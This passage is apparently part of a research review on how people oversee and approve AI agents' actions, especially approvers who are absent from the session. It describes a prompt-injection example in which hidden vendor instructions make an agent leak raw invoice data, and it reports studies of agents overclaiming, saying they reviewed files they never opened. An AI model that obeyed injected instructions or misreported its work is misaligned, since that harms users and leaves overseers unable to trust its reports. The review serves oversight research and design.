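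The formula's weakest assumption is that changes occur at a steady rate. In the refund case, the customer probably got in touch again because nobody had answered, and that led the colleague to pay part of the money. When waiting itself causes the change, the chance of a stale approval rises faster than the formula predicts. It may rise more slowly overnight, when little may happen to an order.

### Why people miss rare dangers

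Two-thirds of the actions in Turan's test set are dangerous, a much higher share than in ordinary work. In OpenAI's snapshot of its own coding agents, the reviewing agent denied seven of 720 requests, or about 1%. People looking for something this rare are more likely to miss it when it appears, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (Wolfe, 2016) describes experiments by Wolfe's group on whether people miss more targets when targets are rare. Volunteers searched for tools in images resembling X-rays of luggage. When only 2% of the images contained a tool, they missed a larger share of the tools than when half did, and they raised fewer false alarms. The group then gave radiologists 100 breast-screening cases, half with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, it also mixed the same cases into a hospital's normal workload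 over many months. Only three or four women in every 1,000 screened have cancer, and the added cases hardly changed how rare it was. The radiologists' miss rate in the normal workload was about 30%, more than double their rate when half the cases had cancer.

When targets are rare, people miss more of them, and the reason seems to be mainly that they want more evidence before reporting one. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People became much more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare (a standardised effect of 1.80, which is very large), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals were no less affected than novices. The true effect may be smaller, because the results show signs of publication bias and fewer than half of the eligible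 comparisons had usable data.

If this holds for approvals, a manager who has seen hundreds of correct refunds could still recognise a bad one but would need stronger evidence before refusing it. Rest wouldn't fix this, because the manager would already expect requests to be correct at the start of the day.

However, the laboratory results may overstate the problem for approvers, who rarely find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people do the opposite and start to count borderline items as members of the rare category. Judging a refund request is arguably closer to sorting than to searching an X-ray, so I wouldn't put a number on the effect for approvals.

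Most of the remedies Wolfe's group tried in the laboratory failed. But a short burst of practice with many targets and full feedback seemed to help, and there is some evidence that it also helps airport screeners. A shop could train its managers similarly, on a set of past refunds that includes many bad ones.

### The practice an overseer loses

That kind of training matters more as agents take over the work. Bainbridge (1983) made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft. Automation handles the routine work and leaves a person to step in when something goes wrong. But people keep their skills by using them, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the results. The operator therefore gets less practice, while the remaining cases are unusual and need more skill than average. Bainbridge concluded that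 the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

The problem may not show in the first generation of overseers. Bainbridge noted a concern that operators who had once run plants by hand were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. A manager who handled refunds for years may know that customers with faulty orders often contact the shop twice, and so check for an earlier refund. A successor who has only approved an agent's requests may not think to check.

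Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions when a business had installed the computer because it made better decisions than they did. They can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Requiring them to keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring the manager to type a reason for each approval could easily fail in the same way.

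Bainbridge proposed regular hands-on work or simulator practice as remedies. The paper argues from experience and earlier studies, and it doesn't measure how fast an approver's judgement declines. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the same concern that overseers may eventually lose the knowledge they need.

### The case for escalating fewer actions

With fewer requests to review, a reviewer would tire less and have more time for each one. A good filter also raises the share of dangerous requests among those that remain. Suppose 1,000 requests include ten dangerous ones, and a filter passes on 100 requests, including nine of the dangerous ones. Dangerous requests then make up 9% of what the reviewer sees, up from 1%.

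Whether this helps depends on what the filter misses. If the person would have missed 30% of the ten bad requests in the full stream but misses only 15% of the nine in the shorter one, the number caught rises from 7 to about 7.7. If the filter had missed two bad requests instead of one, the person would catch only 6.8, and the shop would have been slightly better off with no filter. (These miss rates are also illustrative.)

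A little direct evidence supports escalating only selected cases. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison in which this raised the detection rate by about 15% over blanket oversight, with false alarms held at 1%. The comparison covered covert misbehaviour in only one setting, so it can't establish how much a typical business would gain.

Turan's own guard had to escalate nearly all the safe actions to avoid letting any dangerous one through without review. Turan treated running a forbidden action as 50 times as bad as making an unnecessary request, and with that weighting the best policy was to escalate almost everything. When fatigue was included, the best escalation rates were still 64% to 72%. The test actions were unusually hard, and a guard could probably escalate far fewer in everyday work, but the model does not support cutting requests to a handful regardless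 of how good the filter is.

Bainbridge's argument also suggests a drawback to sending managers fewer requests. A manager who sees two requests a week has plenty of attention for them but gets very little practice. A business that cuts its requests sharply would need to replace that practice, for instance by having managers handle some refunds themselves.

### What changes when the approver is absent

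An absent approver should suffer less from fatigue, provided the requests are few or spread out. The approver can also choose a quiet moment to review them. Bainbridge observed that people solve problems impressively without time pressure but less effectively under it, and Caruso and colleagues cite earlier work in which forcing people to wait before responding reduced the low-prevalence effect. The approver also doesn't have to watch a screen on which almost nothing happens, which Bainbridge said even highly motivated people can't do effectively for more than about half an hour. Because requests wait in a queue, the software can put the riskiest ones first, whereas a live prompt appears whenever the agent reaches that step.

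Much of this depends on the manager using the freedom. Someone who answers between two meetings has little time even if only one request is waiting, so Bartolucci and Vivo's model would predict a quick glance. If the warm-up in Zhang and colleagues' curve is real, a person who answers single requests at odd moments would also never reach their best performance.

Approvers lack context even more when they are absent from the session. Bainbridge described plant operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. They needed that time even though they knew the plant well. A manager who opens a refund request on a phone usually has no such time to catch up.

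A manager who is free to wait may also end up deciding on outdated facts. If the manager sees the refund request at 19:30, feels tired and leaves it until 08:00 the next morning, the illustrative chance that the facts have changed rises from 20% to 53%, so a recheck before payment is even more necessary.

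## Experiments on people approving single actions

In Turan's model, a reviewer catches every dangerous action at first and one in five when exhausted. Real people may do worse than the exhausted reviewer from the start. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. In other experiments, people blocked more than half of the actions they should have. The reasons for this difference matter because an absent approver works under some of the conditions of each experiment but not others.

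### One dangerous command in a coding session

Anthropic makes Claude Code, a coding agent that can ask its user to approve commands before it runs them. The company hired testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, not which behaviour the study measured. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run because only the displayed text had changed.

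The testers blocked the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automated classifier, an AI system that checks each proposed action to block dangerous ones. It blocked 937, or 89%. The classifier alone stopped 800 commands and people alone stopped six. By subtraction, both stopped 137 and neither stopped 110.

| | Tester blocked the command | Tester approved it | Total |
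|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%. Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers also did worse as sessions got longer. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This is the best experimental evidence so far of approval fatigue in people who supervise agents, but tiredness isn't the only possible cause. Someone who has just approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, as in the low-prevalence effect. Anthropic also doesn't say how it chose where in a session the dangerous command appeared.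 If the position wasn't random, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked faster.

The experiment has other limits. Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published the result while making the classifier the default for many customers. It doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked harmless commands in the experiment, and a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. The testers also had nothing of their own at risk. Willison (2026) discusses Anthropic's article in a blog post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. He accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve commands, but notes that it would still have let 11% of the harmful ones through. He also asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks hidden in the material an agent reads.

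Every tester was present in the session. Even if people who are already working with the agent miss most dangerous commands, absent people may not miss even more. The testers were busy with a coding task that the prompts interrupted, whereas an absent approver can pick a quiet moment.

### A day with an assistant that does too much

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people more like the shop's manager. The 113 participants lived in the United States and did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, a trip to the airport and some travel planning. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, such as booking a 35-dollar airport ride. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach. They included buying a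 lounge pass, reading the user's bank transactions and permanently deleting an old timesheet.

Participants worked under one of three arrangements:

- **Per-action approval:** they allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review:** an AI model had let eight actions through in advance and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **Standing rules:** before the day began, they chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, namely spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

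| | Per-action approval | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |

The 53.9% is also a measure of human judgement, since the model passed every case of overreach to a person.

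Standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan had good reason to expect the opposite, because a rule applies even when its author is tired or distracted. Standing rules also blocked 14.5 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants later for the standing-rules group only, which weakens the random assignment. Among participants who had joined before then, the gap with per-action approval was slightly larger, at 25 points.

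### Rules that mostly said "ask"

The rules had little effect because most of them still left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 cases of overreach that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The "never" rules blocked 31 cases without a prompt.

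Participants approved 67% of the overreach that a rule sent back to them, compared with 40% under per-action approval. Some of this difference comes from which prompts people saw. A participant who strongly objected to the assistant reading private messages could choose "never", and so had no prompt to refuse. But that can't be the whole explanation, because 60% of all overreach went ahead under standing rules even when the automatic blocks are included. Perhaps people who had set rules felt they had already made the sensitive decisions. Yan's data can't confirm this, and participants reported feeling similarly in control under all three arrangements.

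Participants also changed their minds. Before the simulated day, Yan asked them about similar actions in general terms. In 56 cases, a participant answered "never" to such a question, then chose an "ask" rule and later saw a prompt for the action. Participants approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have reconsidered sensibly once they saw the details, but a person who wants to keep to an earlier judgement would do better to write it into the rule.

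Only ten of the 35 participants chose "Never" for reading private information. That ban would have blocked both of the assistant's attempts, which were overreach, without stopping any useful work. In the other three categories, a ban would also have blocked some required actions, and participants couldn't know in advance what the assistant would try. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to a particular recipient while asking about new ones.

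The findings about standing rules apply fairly well to absent approvers in one respect, because people write a rule before the action. An "allow" or "never" rule therefore works the same way whether or not the user is present. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so a user who is away still gets the request late. Yan's participants answered their prompts during an 11-minute session, so the study can't show how they would have answered five hours later.

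### Why 59.6% and 13.6% are so far apart

Part of the gap comes from what the two experiments counted. Anthropic's commands were clearly dangerous, whereas Yan counted any action that the user hadn't requested. Someone who approves $12 travel insurance may want it. Under per-action approval, participants blocked 12% of the assistant's attempts to call the airport and confirm the flight, but 79% of its attempts to post publicly that they were travelling. Excluding the airport call raises the overall blocking rate from 59.6% to about 68%, so a stricter definition of harm would probably widen the gap.

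*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approved or denied a coding agent's commands against the clock. The game recorded 409,000 decisions over more than 40,000 plays. About a third of the commands were threats, and the average player missed one threat in three. The game was not a controlled study, but it used the raw commands that developers see.

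*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests from an agent. Half of the requests were malicious. The volunteers saw one of four screens, which gave different amounts of information.

| Study | What people were there to do | Share of requests that were harmful | What the request showed | Harmful requests blocked |
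|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete a coding task | One per session | A command | 13.6% |
| Yan, per-action approval | Supervise an assistant | 39% | A plain description | 59.6% |
| Wauters | Spot threats | About 34% | A raw command | About two-thirds |
| Hossain and colleagues, basic prompt | Judge requests | 50% | A short description | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, fullest screen | Judge requests | 50% | The user's instructions, linked history and combined effect | 75.8% |

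The number of prompts explains only a small part of the difference. Yan's participants saw at most 18, while some of Anthropic's testers saw more than 50. But testers blocked only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had little reason to be tired. In Yan's experiment, people under automated review blocked slightly less overreach even though they answered ten prompts instead of 18.

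Plain language probably helps, but it can't be the main reason either. Yan's participants read descriptions such as "Read your recent bank transactions", which anyone can understand. Developers often see less helpful prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run. Still, Wauters's players missed only 11.7% of the obviously destructive commands, even though the game showed them in raw form. People who know these commands can evidently recognise them when they are looking.

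The players had chosen to play a game about dangerous commands, so they were probably more skilled than average. Anthropic's article calls its own participants "professional testers" in the text and "paid developers" in a chart. If many of them rarely wrote code, part of the 13.6% would be due to a lack of knowledge.

The two remaining explanations are how common harmful requests were and what people thought they were doing. Yan's participants saw overreach in seven of 18 requests, so they soon learned that the assistant often went too far. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command among what could be dozens of harmless ones. Yan also told participants that their job was to make decisions, "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish and each prompt delayed them. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that few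 people absorbed in a task noticed when their agent had been turned against them, although an interrupting alert helped.

These experiments can't separate the effect of seeing many harmful requests from the effect of knowing that judging requests is the job, because wherever harmful requests were common, people also knew they were there to judge them. Both seem likely to matter. In Yan's study, overreach made up 70% of the prompts under automated review and 39% under per-action approval, and the higher share didn't help. But both shares are high enough to keep people suspicious, so we can learn little from the comparison about a shop where one refund request in 100 is wrong.

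Like Anthropic's testers, the manager on the train rarely sees a bad request. The manager's purpose could resemble either group's. A manager who sets aside ten minutes to go through the day's requests is there to judge them, as Yan's participants were, but one who gets a notification during a meeting wants to get back to the meeting.

### What happens when the request hides the history

Hossain and colleagues come closest to testing an approver who hasn't seen the session. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem. To spot it,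 an approver would need to know what the user had said at the start and how the agent had built the file.

The four screens supplied this information in steps. The basic prompt gave only a short description, and volunteers who saw it approved 55.0% of the malicious requests. Adding the exact details of the action reduced this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a complete log of events reduced it to 32.5%. The fourth screen contained the same facts as the log but linked them and included a sentence on their combined effect, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows. Volunteers who used it approved 24.2%.

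The evidence for adding information is stronger than the evidence for arranging it well. With only 20 people per screen, the difference between the log and the fullest screen could be due to chance. Its 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The fullest screen also did no better than the log when the problem depended on several linked steps, as volunteers approved seven of 30 such requests with each.

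The extra information also slowed decisions, from a median of 16 seconds with the basic prompt to 39 with the log and 33 with the fullest screen. Volunteers also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8% with the fullest screen compared with 91.7% with the basic prompt. Most of the improvement therefore came from telling bad requests from good ones more accurately, and only a small part could have come from refusing more requests of every kind.

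This suggests that a good request can give an absent approver some of the context they missed. The manager's phone could show the refund policy and the earlier steps, and half a minute of reading would add little to a delay of hours. But the volunteers saw correct facts, taken from a trusted record of what the agent had done. A summary written by the agent would be less reliable. The experiment also didn't test stale approvals, because nothing changed while the volunteers were deciding.

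### How developers say they read requests

Experiments record what people decide but rarely what they look at. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners directly. They interviewed 18 people who use AI agents, mostly coding agents such as Claude Code, and then based a survey on their answers. Of the 115 survey respondents, 107 answered the questions about permissions.

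Of those respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked mainly at one detail, such as the file named in the request. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that reading every request defeats the purpose of a fast agent, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

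Three-quarters of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Many also set firm limits, with 61.7% saying they would never grant access to sensitive data and 56.1% saying they would never grant full administrative control of a machine. Yan's participants, who had to turn such preferences into rules, mostly chose "ask" instead. The two groups differ in background and faced different questions, but people may find it easier to state a firm limit in a survey than to set a rule that could block something useful.

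The study relies on self-reports, and Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and online communities, so people with strong views on permissions may be over-represented. The 47.7% who said they read carefully can't be compared directly with the 13.6% of commands that Anthropic's testers blocked, but other answers help in interpreting that experiment. 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. Anthropic's testers couldn't break anything of their own in the test environment, so they had a sensible reason to be relaxed, and they might well have caught more in their employer's code.

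Absent approvers can use only some of the cues these practitioners describe. A manager can see on a phone that a request would delete a file or pay out a large sum. But the manager can't recognise a request as unexpected, or as a poor fit for the task, without knowing what the task was and how far the agent had got. More than two-thirds of respondents also said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent while it works, which someone outside the session can't do.

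Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approval as a preference. Some agents offer to remember a "yes" or learn from past choices, which could turn a tired user's habits into a standing rule. An absent user would notice the mistake more slowly, because the agent would stop sending the requests that might have revealed it.

### An experiment with an absent approver

None of these studies made people wait before answering or sent the request to a second device. Hossain and colleagues hid the session from some volunteers, but those volunteers were sitting at a screen to judge requests. Nobody has yet tested the full situation, in which a person does other work and later answers an agent's question on a phone.

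A suitable experiment could use the shop's refunds. Participants would be people who already handle customer complaints, and for three weeks they would receive an agent's refund requests alongside their normal work. Chance would decide three things for each person:

- whether a request arrives as soon as the agent pauses or about five hours later
- whether it arrives on a work computer or on a phone
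- whether the person has followed the agent's session or sees only the request

Experiments have to assign the delay at random because people who choose to answer late may also be busier or less interested. A simple comparison of quick and slow answers would mix the effect of the delay with the effects of those differences.

Nearly all the requests would be correct, as in an ordinary shop, but each participant would get one refund that was wrong from the start, such as a payment to the wrong customer. A separate test, counted separately, would use refunds that became outdated during the wait, which even an attentive person might be unable to notice. The researchers would also have to count the correct refunds that people refused. They could change only the displayed text, as Anthropic did, so that no customer lost money.

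The experiment would have to be large if each person saw only one bad request. Suppose that present approvers catch 13.6% of bad requests and the researchers want to detect a rise to 20% among absent ones. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they would need about 530 people in each group. Since every participant counts towards all three comparisons, about 1,060 people in total would be enough to test each main effect, which is almost exactly the size of Anthropic's study. Testing whether one factor changes the effect of another, such as whether using a phone matters more after a long delay, would take many more.

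If people did badly mainly because they hadn't seen the session, a shop could include more of it in the request. If the phone was the problem, the shop could hold important requests until the manager was back at a desk, though this would mean a longer wait.

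## Experiments on people returning to an agent's work without its context

If absent approvers miss bad requests because they haven't seen the session, a good account of the session might solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington that tested several kinds of account. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents.

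The participants checked the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research agent that browses the web. As it works, it produces a trace that includes its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Participants had to judge work they hadn't followed closely, which most of the experiments on single prompts didn't require, though nobody in these studies approved a payment from a phone hours later.

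### Three tasks at once

In the multitasking study, people ran three tasks at once, so they couldn't watch everything the agent did. Although they could edit its plan, take over its browser and try again, many of the finished attempts were wrong.

| Task | Finished attempts | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart | 9 | 1 |
| List every tuna appetizer on a recipe site | 10 | 5 |
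| Work out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures combine the agent's mistakes with the person's failure to notice or fix them, so they don't measure how often people catch mistakes. In the failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two.

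Eight of the 12 participants wanted to leave the agent running and come back later. Nine complained that the trace was too long or repetitive. One said that after missing a point, "it's hard for me to go back".

### What a returning reviewer would have to check

The aquarium task looks like simple arithmetic. A family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, plans four visits in a year. The saving is

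4 × (one day's tickets for the family) − (annual passes)

To see how this can go wrong, suppose (with invented prices) that an adult ticket costs 40 dollars, the older child's costs 25, the younger child gets in free and the passes cost 300. Tickets then cost 105 dollars for one day and 420 for four, so the passes save the family 120 dollars. A reviewer who checks only the arithmetic will find nothing wrong.

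| What to check | What happened in the study | The saving if the agent was wrong, at the invented prices |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent find the child's price? | In six attempts it guessed, and three of those participants noticed | 140 dollars, if the real price is 30 |
| Does the family get the discount for Washington residents? | The agent assumed not, and two participants noticed | 60 dollars, if residents pay 5 less per ticket |
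| Which day's price applies? | Prices changed daily, and three participants each wanted a different calculation | 180 dollars, if weekend tickets cost 5 more |

One of the two people who noticed the residency assumption did so because Magentic-UI raised it. The other happened to be watching at the right moment, which an absent reviewer can't do. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but still decided to trust the answer.

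### Judging finished work from a summary

The summary study tested whether a shorter account would help. Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and were returning after it had finished. They saw its answer with one of three summaries, had access to the full trace, and decided whether the answer was correct.

| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers found | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
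|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's main steps, in order | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written explanation with links to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | A checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 of 23 judgements. The specification looks best, but each summary had its own three tasks, so the specification's tasks may have been easier. People also spent the most time on the specification and went back to the full trace more often with it than with the other summaries. Some found a checklist separated from the agent's steps confusing.

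### A faster search that found no more errors

For the interface study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reviewer to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants again imagined returning to finished work. Each judged four answers with this interface and four with a version of the original one. Half of the answers were wrong.

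| Measure | Original interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval for g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time taken when the person found the error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the person missed the error, from 1 to 7 | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual results vary, with a slight correction for small samples. For time, the difference is 41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds, which gives 0.67, or 0.65 after the correction. The sign is negative because the new interface took less time.

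By convention, a g of 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the times follow a bell curve, a g of −0.65 means the average successful search with the new interface was faster than about 74% of those with the original. A g of 0.85 means the average person who missed an error with the new interface was more confident than about 80% of those who missed one with the original.

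The evidence for the time saving is weak because the interval includes zero and the figure covers only cases in which people found the error. Across all judgements, people saved about 12 seconds (g = −0.29).

The accuracy result is even less encouraging than it looks from the 0.18 alone. Judging by the published averages, participants found 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The new interface produced two more correct judgements out of 48, but only because they rejected two fewer right answers.

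The increase in confidence is also uncertain, since its interval only just excludes zero. If it holds up, it would matter because a manager who is wrong but confident probably won't open the order record before approving a refund, as they might if they were unsure.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green check marks beside the requirements may have contributed. The researchers prepared the annotations by hand but followed the agent's trace, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as complete still got a check mark. They also note that participants could use a browser and often redid the task themselves, which may have hidden a real difference between the interfaces.

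### Why a reasonable process persuades people

In the summary study, half of the participants accepted at least one wrong answer because the agent's process seemed reasonable. A description such as "found the ticket prices, multiplied by four visits and subtracted the cost of the passes" is persuasive because it matches how a careful person would do the task. But readers can't tell from it whether the agent found the child's price or guessed it.

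The full trace might reveal that the agent guessed, but few people read all of it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports that long logs left participants disoriented when they had to confirm an agent's steps. A summary is easier to read, but it may omit the line that reveals the guess.

Some errors do show up in an outline of the process. In *From Review to Reuse*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 people flawed agent runs to judge. They all watched a replay of the run in a chat window, and in half of the sessions they could also open a graph of the steps. They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

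The graph was more detailed than the flowcharts, and people could inspect the data going in and out of each step, which may explain why it did better. Its benefit also depended on the kind of error. When the agent had sent two groups of news articles to the wrong places, the graph showed the wrong connections, and five of six people noticed, compared with one of six without it. When the agent had accepted a fictional place on a CV as European, the steps looked normal, and three of six people noticed with the graph, compared with two of six without it.

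People did best when they compared sources, for example by checking the task's instructions against the agent's output. They judged correctly in 17 of the 23 sessions where they did this, but in only one of the ten where they looked at the output alone. Careful people may be more likely to compare sources, so the comparison may not explain the whole difference. Every run contained an error, so the experiment can't show whether the graph would have made people reject good work.

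The manager's refund request resembles the CV case because every step of the agent's work looks normal. The manager would have to compare the request with the current order record to find the colleague's later refund.

### Tools for reviewing long runs

*Atlas* (Suh, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people who had actually been away while an agent worked. Fourteen researchers each submitted two research questions, and an agent worked on each question for 84 minutes on average. The participants then reviewed one run in an ordinary workspace with a chat window and a document viewer, and the other in the Atlas workspace, which shows the agent's decisions as a tree, including options it rejected or postponed. Both workspaces contained the complete transcript.

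Participants gave Atlas a median rating of 6.0 for understanding the agent's decisions, compared with 3.8 for the ordinary workspace. Their median workload score was 8.8 with Atlas and 12.0 with the ordinary workspace, on a scale that runs to 20. But Suh and colleagues didn't measure whether participants judged the work more accurately. High ratings are weak evidence of better oversight, because people in the interface study grew more confident without finding more errors.

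In a smaller trial, six of the participants used Atlas for about a week in their own research. One of them had understood from the agent's chat summary that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had failed to retrieve the intended dataset.

In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a viewer that displays an agent's run as a timeline and a feed of its activities. Eight participants answered questions about each run in an average of 90 seconds with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds with an existing viewer, and got 93% right instead of 80%. One participant scored 50% with the existing viewer, which accounts for some of the accuracy gap.

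The questions were about particular facts, such as how long the agent had spent on a step or which files it had produced, and came with guidance on where to look. This is useful for a manager who already wonders whether anyone has refunded part of an order, but less so for one who hasn't thought to ask.

### When the agent writes its own account

An approver outside the session often depends on the agent's own summary. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents. The agent's closing report mentioned about one in eleven of its actions, and a language model that read only the report could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the session's log.

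The low share isn't alarming in itself, because a good summary leaves out most routine steps. A more worrying result is that reports were no less complete in sessions that later needed human correction, so an approver couldn't use a thin report as a warning sign. The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of what the agent had done. A manager who approved a plan in the morning could therefore read a report that resembled it in the evening and miss the departure.

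Agents also describe work they haven't done. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files. In 68% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file completely unread. In 80% of those runs, its report either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

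These were file reviews, and an agent handling one refund has far fewer steps it could skip. Still, if a request to the manager includes the statement that the agent "checked the order history", the software should take that statement from its record of tool calls.

Even a trusted record can be incomplete. Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software behind their fullest approval screen on 120 actions that broke the user's instructions. It detected 107, missed seven and marked six as unknown. They recommend showing unknowns as gaps, which at least alerts the reviewer to look further.

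### What a request to an absent approver should contain

These results and the earlier approval experiment by Hossain and colleagues suggest several things to include. Suppose the shop's software detects the colleague's partial refund of $120 and asks the manager about the remaining $360.

| Item | In the refund request | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exact effect | Pay 360 dollars to this customer's card for this order | Tested: people approved fewer malicious requests |
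| Original instructions and history | The refund policy, the complaint and the agent's steps | Tested as a pair: approvals fell further |
| Combined effect | The customer will have received 480 dollars in total for a 480-dollar order | Tested: approvals fell again, but that could be chance |
| Assumptions and missing facts | The agent found no record that the faulty product had come back | Tested only as part of larger designs, with no clear gain in errors found |
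| A route to the evidence | A link to the current order record | Tested only as part of larger designs, with mixed results |
| What has changed | A colleague refunded 120 dollars at 16:10 | Not tested in these studies |
| Whether the shop can undo it | The shop would have to ask the customer for the money back | Not tested in these studies |
| What happens without an answer | The agent pays nothing | Not tested in these studies |
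| A way to change the request | A box for a different amount | Not tested in these studies |

The untested items come mostly from design advice and what users say they want. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends marking how easily an action can be undone, stating what happens if nobody answers, and offering "modify" beside "approve" and "reject". Four participants in the multitasking study also wanted to propose an alternative when the agent asked for approval. The software practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' study cared whether an action matched their wishes, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

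A request to approve a message should include its full text. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) reports that nearly all the students in its study were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first. The paper recommends a preview, but we can't infer from the students' dissatisfaction how many bad emails a preview would stop.

I think the most important untested item for an absent approver is what has changed since the agent paused. The software should check this when the manager opens the request and name the records it checked, since "No changes" alone could create the same false confidence as a green check mark.

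Including everything at full length would bring back the problem of the long trace. The interface study showed the trace and screenshots side by side on a wide display, an arrangement that wouldn't fit on a phone. A sensible layout would put the exact effect, recent changes and missing facts on the first screen and link to the history and records. None of these studies tested that layout, and some managers would never open the links.

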